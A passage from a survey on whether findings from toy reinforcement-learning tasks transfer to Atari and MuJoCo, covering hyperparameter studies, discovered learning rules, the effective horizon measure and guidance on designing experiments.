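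These scores exaggerate the contrast between agents and games. They are based on the gap between each hyperparameter value's best and worst rank across the situations compared, so they tend to rise with the number of situations. If five values were ranked at random, the score would average 0.4 for two agents and almost 1 for 26 games. The scores between the two agents were all below 0.5, which is only modest evidence of agreement, although many were lower still in short training. Obando-Ceron and colleagues also average the ranks of values whose error bars overlap, which lowers the score for hyperparameters that make little difference.

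The individual results are more convincing because they do not depend on how many games go into a summary score. The ranking of batch sizes could completely reverse from one game to another, as it did between Kangaroo and Gopher. The best values also changed between short and long training, even for a small constant that Adam includes mainly to avoid numerical errors.

Comparisons between toy and complex tasks usually change the length of training as well as the task. Rajan and colleagues' Atari runs, for example, were 500 times as long as their toy runs. The two regimes in the hyperparameter study used the same games but differed in training length by a factor of 100, and this changed which settings were best. When a setting from a toy task fails on Atari, the cause may therefore be the longer training rather than the more complex game. Running the toy task for much longer would test this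 with little compute.

### 160,000 runs on recorded data

*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of this kind, and it covers offline learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded episodes without acting in the environment during training. The researchers trained 162,864 policies on 114 datasets, half from continuous control and half from Atari, using nearly a million GPU hours. Some of the ten algorithms they tested use the recorded rewards, and others only imitate the recorded behaviour.

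Offline agents do not explore, so the study's results do not apply to exploration methods such as noisy networks or ε-greedy. They do show how unstable comparisons can be even without the randomness that exploration adds.

Algorithm rankings did not carry over well from one complex suite to another. CQL, which keeps its value estimates deliberately low, came last on continuous control but third of five on Atari. BCQ, which restricts the agent to actions close to those in the data, led on a set of maze tasks but did poorly on Atari. A very simple method that copies the actions from the best recorded episodes did best on Atari.

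Omi and colleagues also drew thousands of random subsets from the 57 continuous-control datasets and checked whether the same algorithm won on each subset as on the full set. Among subsets of 10 datasets, 25% had a different winner on both summary measures. The share fell to 15% with 20 datasets and about 10% with 25. Two separate benchmarks of the same size would probably disagree more often, because each subset is part of the full set it is compared with. By searching among the subsets, they could put any of three algorithms clearly in first place with only 10 or 12 datasets, about as many as some well-known papers used.

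Tuning also changed which algorithm ranked higher. Across the 49 datasets, BCQ was ahead of IQL, another value-based method, with published settings, but IQL was ahead after thorough tuning. Of the 200 configurations tried for each algorithm and dataset, the first 25 to 50 brought most of the improvement in score. In continuous control, the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle, so a researcher can have good scores for every algorithm and still misidentify the best one.

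In continuous control, the most influential hyperparameter varied by algorithm and sometimes by task. With the datasets combined, it was the discount factor for BCQ, network size for Decision Transformer (which predicts actions from a desired return) and the learning rate for ACT (which predicts short sequences of actions). On several tasks, though, the length of those sequences mattered most for ACT. On Atari, the learning rate was the most influential for every algorithm.

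Results on Atari may look steadier partly because the Atari datasets are more alike. Omi and colleagues generated them all in the same way and at the same size, whereas the continuous-control datasets cover mazes, hand manipulation, kitchen tasks and running robots, with data recorded from people, scripts and trained agents. They also measure a setting's influence by its rank correlation with the score, which can miss the influence of a setting that works best in the middle of its range.

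Omi and colleagues report a more encouraging result for choosing hyperparameters on one set of tasks and using them on another. They set each hyperparameter's new default to its median value among the best 10% of configurations on a group of training environments, then tested these defaults on 25 held-out environments.

| Settings | Score on unseen environments |
|---|---|
| Existing library defaults | 0.47 |
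| Medians from other environments | 0.70 |
| Full tuning on the environment itself | 0.93 |

On this scale, 0 is random behaviour and 1 is the average of the recorded episodes. The transferred defaults gave about half the benefit of full tuning without any trials on the new environment. The best values differ between tasks, but good values often lie in overlapping ranges. The medians came from many full-size environments, so this result does not show that a single toy task would work as well.

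### Learning rules discovered on toy tasks

Some researchers have used a computer to design a learning rule on toy tasks, then run the rule unchanged on Atari games. This is an unusually demanding test of transfer because the rule keeps any assumptions that suit only small tasks.

*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) replaced the usual update equations with a neural network. Each agent outputs its action probabilities and a prediction, which is a list of 30 numbers with no meaning at the start. After every 20 steps, the rule network processes the recent rewards, the probabilities of the chosen actions and the predictions, from the latest step to the earliest. It then outputs changes to the policy and the predictions. Many agents learn with this shared rule at once, each in its own environment, and an outer training loop adjusts the rule so that agents using it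 earn more reward.

The rule never receives the observations or actions themselves, so it can be applied to either a grid or a screen image. This restriction is a strong inductive bias, which Oh and colleagues chose to keep the rule from overfitting to the toy tasks.

They trained on five variations each of three kinds of task, which were grid worlds with objects in fixed places, grid worlds with objects in random places, and short chains in which the first action determines a reward at the end of the episode. They meant the tasks to cover basic difficulties such as delayed and noisy rewards. On most of them, the discovered rule beat A2C, a standard actor-critic algorithm closely related to A3C. When Oh and colleagues examined the 30 numbers, they found that agents trained with the rule had learned to predict something much like future reward and to use some of those predictions as targets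 for others, even though nobody had built in the idea of a value function. A version of the rule given an ordinary value function from the start did much worse and was not clearly better than A2C.

The rule reached superhuman scores on 14 Atari games, although it had trained on nothing more complex than a grid world. It did not match A2C across the games as a whole. Including the delayed-reward chains in training helped, which suggests that at least one difficulty isolated in a toy task also matters in the games.

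The discovered rule could therefore still learn on Atari, but it performed worse than A2C there after outperforming it on the toy tasks. This is partly to be expected, since the outer loop had optimised the rule for those toy tasks and nobody had optimised A2C for them. Researchers also still have to choose hyperparameters by hand when they use the rule in a new environment.

In *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues (2021) searched over formulas for the loss function, written as graphs of simple operations. People can read these formulas, which makes them easier to check. The researchers scored the candidates on small control tasks and grid worlds. Starting from nothing, the search rediscovered temporal-difference learning, the principle behind Q-learning. Starting from DQN, it produced two new algorithms that also performed well on other small tasks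 and on Atari games.

Both resemble then-recent methods designed to stop Q-learning from overestimating values. Overestimation comes from taking the maximum over noisy estimates, which an agent does both on a grid and in a game, so the resemblance gives a reason to expect transfer that the Atari scores alone would not. Double Q-learning, one of Rainbow's six additions, addresses the same problem.

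More recent work has used language models to propose update rules. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) gave every discovered algorithm the same policy network, optimiser and learning rate, so that differences in score would come from the update rule. This removes an obvious confounder, but Omi and colleagues' results suggest that a different learning rate could have changed the ranking. The search may also favour rules that happen to suit the learning rate it was given.

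Several of the researchers behind the toy-trained rule later published a successor, DiscoRL, in *Nature*. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025, *disco rl*) discovered the first version on the 57 Atari games instead of toy tasks, then tested it on two suites not used to discover it, ProcGen and DMLab-30. For a second version, they added those suites to the training set, bringing it to 103 environments. They also tested both versions on other unseen games, including NetHack and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The discovered rules matched or beat the best existing algorithms on several of these benchmarks.

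They report that the rule improves with the number, variety and complexity of its training environments, and with the total amount of experience. This is the most direct evidence that toy tasks limit what a discovered rule can learn. But the second version's environments were more numerous, more varied and harder, so comparing it with the first cannot show how much of the improvement came from complexity. A larger, more varied set of toy tasks might also have produced a better rule than the original 15. Such comparisons are still scarce. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, found that researchers had hardly compared the different ways of discovering learning rules.

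## Where transfer stops and how to decide what to run

A toy finding that doesn't hold on Atari or MuJoCo is most useful when researchers can work out why. The toy task may lack a difficulty that matters in the complex one, or the complex task may already contain the difficulty under study. The larger network, the longer training, or an interaction between settings that never arises in the toy task can also change the result. Researchers can often tell these causes apart with a fairly small follow-up experiment.

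### Difficulties the toy task leaves out

In MDP Playground's continuous task, each part of the action moves the point along one axis, so an agent can learn to steer left and right without knowing anything about up and down. But robot joints affect each other. Torque at an elbow also pushes back on the shoulder, and how far a shoulder movement carries the hand depends on how bent the elbow is. In *Issues with Measuring Task Complexity via Random Policies in Robotic Tasks*, Nkhumise, Talamali and Gilra (2026) compare a one-link arm 1.65 metres long with a two-link arm of the same total length. They matched the lengths to make errors at the tip equally large, but their own formula gives different errors. If every joint angle is off by 0.01 radians, the tip is off by at most 1.65 centimetres on the one-link arm and 2.35 centimetres on the two-link arm, where the shoulder error moves the whole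 arm and the elbow error adds to it.

Rajan and colleagues suspect that this kind of coupling made the action range matter more on HalfCheetah than on their toy task, which they acknowledge does not capture it. A researcher could test this by locking most of a robot's joints, then gradually freeing them. If a toy finding holds with one free joint but weakens as more are freed, coupling is a likely cause. Extra joints also mean more actions to learn, so a toy task with the same number of independent axes would be a sensible control.

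Learning from images can raise or lower an agent's performance. In *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL*, Conserva, Sasso and Rauber (2025) trained DQN on the same tasks using either images or a list of numbers that fully describes the state. The tasks included small grid worlds and simplified versions of the Atari games Freeway and Breakout, with five seeds per setting. DQN did worse with images on the plain grid worlds, but worse with the list on Freeway and Breakout. They suggest that neural networks may handle long lists of object positions badly, but say that no available tool can identify the reason.

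Atari allows a similar comparison, because an agent can read the console's memory instead of the screen. If delay hurts the memory-reading agent much as it did on the toy task, but affects the screen-reading agent differently, the difference is probably due to the images. The comparison is imperfect because the memory also contains information that the screen doesn't show.

Those hidden facts matter when they affect what happens next. MDP Playground hides only information about rewards in its toy tasks and leaves hidden dynamics to future work. In many games an agent also needs its memory to infer where objects are moving, and a history long enough for that may be too short to trace a delayed reward to its cause. A direct test is to add one hidden variable, such as an enemy's speed, to the observation. If the toy finding then reappears, hidden dynamics were preventing it from transferring.

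The Synthetic Monitoring Environments have different gaps. Pleiss and colleagues designed the transitions to keep states evenly spread, and they accept that this rules out discontinuous dynamics, severe bottlenecks and heavy-tailed distributions. These are common in robotics and games. A foot hitting the ground changes the forces on a leg almost instantly, and in Montezuma's Revenge the player has to get through a series of narrow passages. An exploration method good at finding such passages would look useless in an environment without them. A researcher can check for bottlenecks by recording which parts of the complex task the agents reached.

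### Built-in difficulties, scale and interactions

When the complex task already contains the difficulty being added, as Breakout probably does with delay, adding a little more makes little difference. This typically shows up as performance that stays flat at first and falls only at much higher levels of the added difficulty. If performance never falls, the agent may be robust, or it may have learned too little for its performance to drop.

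Noise is easier to control than delay, and Rajan and colleagues say their wrappers can set its exact amount in a complex task. For transition noise, this depends on the software settings. Atari games are deterministic after the opening moves, but many researchers turn on "sticky actions", which repeat the previous action with some probability, often 25%. Sticky actions are a form of transition noise, so a noise sweep with them turned on starts well above zero.

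Differences in scale can also stop a toy result from transferring in less obvious ways. In their early preprint, Rajan and colleagues warn that complex tasks need bigger networks, and that these need different hyperparameters, such as a bigger replay buffer (the store of past steps the agent trains on). A buffer of one million steps holds every step of a 20,000-step toy run, but only the latest tenth of a 10-million-step Atari run. A toy experiment might show that it hardly matters how the agent picks old steps to train on, but only because the buffer never discarded any. Cutting the toy buffer to 2,000 steps would reproduce the Atari proportion in a run of about half a minute. If the toy result changes to match the Atari one, the researcher has found the cause without another Atari run.

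An interaction with a second setting is the hardest cause to find because the researcher has to guess which setting is involved. For example, squared error helped DQN on Atari with one optimiser but not with another, and reward clipping changes the effect of reward noise. In such cases, the toy finding reappears when the researcher runs the complex task with the second setting at its toy value. The best candidates are settings that differ between the two experiments, so a good first step is to list them all.

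### What the designers of MDP Playground claim

The journal version of *MDP Playground* advises researchers not to use its toy tasks to tune an agent's final hyperparameters for a complex task, or to expect them to predict top scores on complex benchmarks, which can depend on many small tricks. Rajan and colleagues also think the toy tasks probably separate similar agents less well than complex tasks do. The testbed does not cover tasks with several agents, several objectives or rules that change over time.

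The early preprint already contained some of these limits, but it made much stronger claims about transfer. After finding that the time unit had a best value on the toy task, Rajan and colleagues tuned it on HalfCheetah and wrote that the insight "clearly transferred to the complex case". They listed "significant improvements" on complex environments among their main contributions. The journal version reports "finding similar results on all environments" and no longer lists the improvements among the contributions. The preprint's limitations section says that toy tasks can yield only "high-level insights that transfer", and the journal version drops "that transfer".

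Both versions report that scores doubled in some cases, but the toy task contributed less to that gain than the preprint implies. It showed that a time unit can be too short or too long, which is true of almost any control task, because very short steps achieve little and very long ones overshoot. Rajan and colleagues learned whether HalfCheetah's default was too short or too long by trying different values on HalfCheetah, not from the toy task.

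The journal version still reports difficulties transferring from toy to complex environments, so it differs from the earlier version only in degree. Even so, the toy task was useful because it gave the researchers a good reason to examine a setting that most others leave alone.

### Should researchers build their own tests?

Castro is wary of benchmarks that researchers build for their own research, because the design may reflect what they expect or hope to find. He sees a particular risk in new benchmarks that test a single capability. The roughly 60 games in the usual Atari suite don't have this problem, since professional designers made them for people to enjoy. When researchers need something new, he would rather they extend a familiar benchmark, for example by hiding part of the screen in Atari.

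This bias can arise without dishonesty. A researcher whose agent remembers five observations might set the longest delay at four steps because that seems reasonable. The agent would then handle every delay in the test, and readers might conclude that it handles delays in general.

Defenders of purpose-built tasks reply that researchers can separate the causes of a failure only when they know the task's rules. Rajan et al. and Pleiss et al. both argue this about their own testbeds.

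A purpose-built task can lead to a correct explanation of a problem that hardly matters elsewhere. Testing on independent games can show that an agent fails at something people care about, but not why it fails. The experimenter also still influences the result, because the choice of games can determine whether DQN or Rainbow performs better.

Castro accepts that carefully designed experiments in small environments can give insights that hold across Atari, and cites the re-examination of Rainbow that he co-wrote. Wrappers are a good compromise because the experimenter controls one difficulty and someone else designed the rest of the task. For toy tasks, one safeguard is to fix the levels before testing the new agent, or to let a colleague choose them.

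### Measuring the difficulty of real benchmarks

In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) object to MDP Playground and bsuite for different reasons. These testbeds show which properties make a task harder but don't explain why, and their tasks are artificial. Laidlaw et al. wanted to calculate how hard an existing benchmark is for agents that explore at random.

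Their measure is based on a very simple algorithm called GORP (Greedy Over Random Policy). From the start of an episode, GORP tries every possible sequence of k actions. After each sequence it plays at random until the episode ends, and it repeats this m times and averages the returns. It then commits to the first action of the best sequence and moves on to the next step, until it has chosen an action for the whole episode. With A possible actions and T steps per episode, the total is T² × Aᵏ × m steps. The effective horizon combines k and m in a single number:

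H = min over k of (k + log_A m_k)

Here m_k is the smallest number of random playouts that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. GORP then needs T² × A^H steps in total. For example, with four actions, k = 1 and m_k = 64, H = 1 + log₄ 64 = 4.

The effective horizon is often far shorter than the episode. For the first 50 steps of Freeway, which has three actions, it is at most 10.2. This implies that learning the task takes up to about 180 million steps of experience, compared with about 10²⁵ in the worst case for a task of this size. PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 1.5 million, so the estimate is still more than a hundred times too high, though much closer than the worst-case figure.

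To test the measure, Laidlaw and colleagues built BRIDGE, a set of 155 deterministic tasks from 67 Atari games, 55 levels of the Procgen games and 33 MiniGrid grid worlds. A program listed every state and transition in each task, and some tasks have tens of millions of states. The researchers had to shorten many of the games to make this possible, and the longest episodes last 200 steps.

"Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon" reports that an agent could often play perfectly by always choosing the action with the highest average return if all later moves were random. PPO usually succeeded on tasks with this property and usually failed on the others.

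| Number of tasks | PPO finds an optimal policy | PPO does not |
|---|---|---|
| Best action under random play is optimal | 80 | 24 |
| Best action under random play is not always optimal | 15 | 36 |

On the tasks each agent solved, the rank correlation between the number of steps predicted by the effective horizon and the actual number was 0.81 for PPO and 0.74 for DQN. The two agents' results had a correlation of 0.77 with each other, so the effective horizon predicts an agent's learning time about as well as another agent's results do. It also predicted with 86% accuracy whether an agent would solve a task within 5 million steps. Always guessing success would have been right for 61% of the tasks with PPO and 75% with DQN.

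The effective horizon doesn't capture the difficulty that delayed rewards can cause. It stays short even if all the rewards in an episode arrive at the end, because GORP evaluates an action by the total return, regardless of when the rewards arrive. The delay does matter for DQN, which may credit a late reward to the wrong action. Rajan and colleagues make a related point about another theoretical measure of difficulty, which assumes that the agent knows the true state, although agents facing delayed rewards often don't.

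A follow-up, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), introduced randomness into the BRIDGE tasks by adding sticky actions. GORP doesn't work on these tasks because it learns a fixed list of actions and has to return to exactly the same states. The paper replaced it with SQIRL, which also explores at random but trains a neural network to estimate the values. SQIRL solved 85% of the tasks that PPO and DQN both solved, and none that both failed. This suggests that, even when the agent has to generalise between states, random exploration works largely because the effective horizon is short.

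The effective horizon is hard to use for choosing tasks because calculating it normally requires a complete table of the task. *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (2025) used random tasks with at most 122 states and still had to estimate it by simulation. For a full-length game, running GORP itself is more practical. When Laidlaw and colleagues did this on deterministic versions of seven Atari games, GORP beat both PPO and DQN on two games and one of them on three more.

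The effective horizon also predicts less well when the form of the observations varies. Conserva and colleagues tried to predict DQN's regret from the effective horizon, two other standard measures and the type of task. Their formula for agents that received lists of numbers accounted for 60% of the variation, and the one for agents that received images accounted for 30%. A single formula for both accounted for only 9%. The 9% understates how well the measures predict regret, because the single formula could only add or subtract a fixed amount for images, while images helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

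Other measures based on random play can even put tasks in the wrong order. Policy information capacity (PIC) measures how much knowing the weights of a random, untrained network helps predict its return, and a high value is supposed to indicate an easy task. Nkhumise and colleagues calculated it for their robot arms from 10,000 random networks. PIC rated the two-link arm easier than the one-link arm, and a closely related measure rated sparse rewards easier than dense ones. They suspect this happens because random networks almost never include a good one. PIC also counts any difference in return, so a task may look easy only because random networks fail at it with many different returns. For now, a researcher can't look up the difficulty of a complex task and pick a toy task to match.

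### What to run

The wording of the claim should determine the experiment.

| The claim | What to run |
|---|---|
| A component reduces the harm from a factor in a fully known task | The toy task |
| An agent's code has a serious bug | The toy task, then a second implementation |
| The finding survives images, coupled joints or hidden dynamics | The toy task, then a mid-sized task that adds only that difficulty |
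| The finding holds on Atari or MuJoCo | The toy task, a mid-sized task if there is an obvious gap, then several complex tasks |
| One of two similar agents scores higher on Atari, or a certain setting is best there | Atari from the start |

A toy task is enough when the claim is only about how a learning rule behaves. It can also refute a general claim, because a component that is supposed to help with delay in all cases should help in the simplest one. But a poor toy result is not enough reason to abandon an idea altogether, as Munchausen reinforcement learning shows.

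A mid-sized task is worth running only if its result could change the plan, and it should differ from the toy task in as few ways as possible. A two-link arm is a better test of whether coupling matters than HalfCheetah, which also has a body to balance and feet that hit the ground. Rajan and colleagues note that making a toy task more like a complex one tends to make it harder to learn, so it stops being a quick test. If a mid-sized task needs nearly as much computation as the complex one, the researcher may as well skip it.

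Going straight to the complex benchmark makes sense for choosing final hyperparameters, measuring small differences between agents and pursuing record scores, all uses that Rajan and colleagues rule out for their toy tasks. It also makes sense when nobody can say which simple difficulty is involved. A toy experiment can follow if the complex task produces a failure that needs explaining.

To let readers judge a claim of transfer, a report should state:

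- the exact finding on the toy task, with the levels, the number of seeds and how the researchers tuned the agents;
- what they expected on the complex task before running it, and every complex task they tried, including those where the finding failed;
- every other difference between the two experiments, such as the network, the length of training, the frame stack and reward clipping;
- the discount factor in training and in scoring;
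- which games they used for tuning and which for the final test, with separate results for each game.

The last two items, and much of the third, come from Castro.

### An example: memory and delayed rewards

Suppose a researcher believes that seeing past observations helps DQN cope with delayed rewards. The researcher can test this on MDP Playground's discrete task by training DQN with one observation as input and with five, each with no reward delay and with a delay of four steps. With 100 seeds for each combination, the 400 runs take about four hours on one laptop core. If the claim is only about how DQN learns in a fully known task, the researcher can stop there.

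The Synthetic Monitoring Environments would be the wrong choice for this test, because their observations include the sum of undelivered rewards. The effective horizon wouldn't help either, because it can stay short no matter how late the rewards arrive.

If the researcher wants to show that a history helps in games, a higher score on Atari might have nothing to do with delay, because a longer history also helps the agent see how objects are moving. MinAtar is a good intermediate step because a single frame already shows the direction of movement. Testing the same two agents on MinAtar's Space Invaders with and without a four-step delay, using 10 seeds for each combination, would take 40 runs, or about 20 GPU days.

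If delay hurts the agent with one observation and the longer history removes most of that harm, it is reasonable to go on to Atari. If delay hurts neither agent, the experiment hasn't tested the claim, and the researcher needs a longer delay or a different game. If the agent with the longer history does worse even without delay, it may need more training because its input is larger. If delay hurts both agents equally even after enough training, the toy finding has not transferred to this game, and it would be a mistake to spend hundreds of CPU days on Atari before finding out why.

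Even a good result on Atari would support only a narrow claim, for example that a nine-frame history recovered half of the performance DQN lost to an eight-step reward delay in Qbert. It would not show that delayed rewards require memory, because a learning rule that assigned credit better might do as well without any history.
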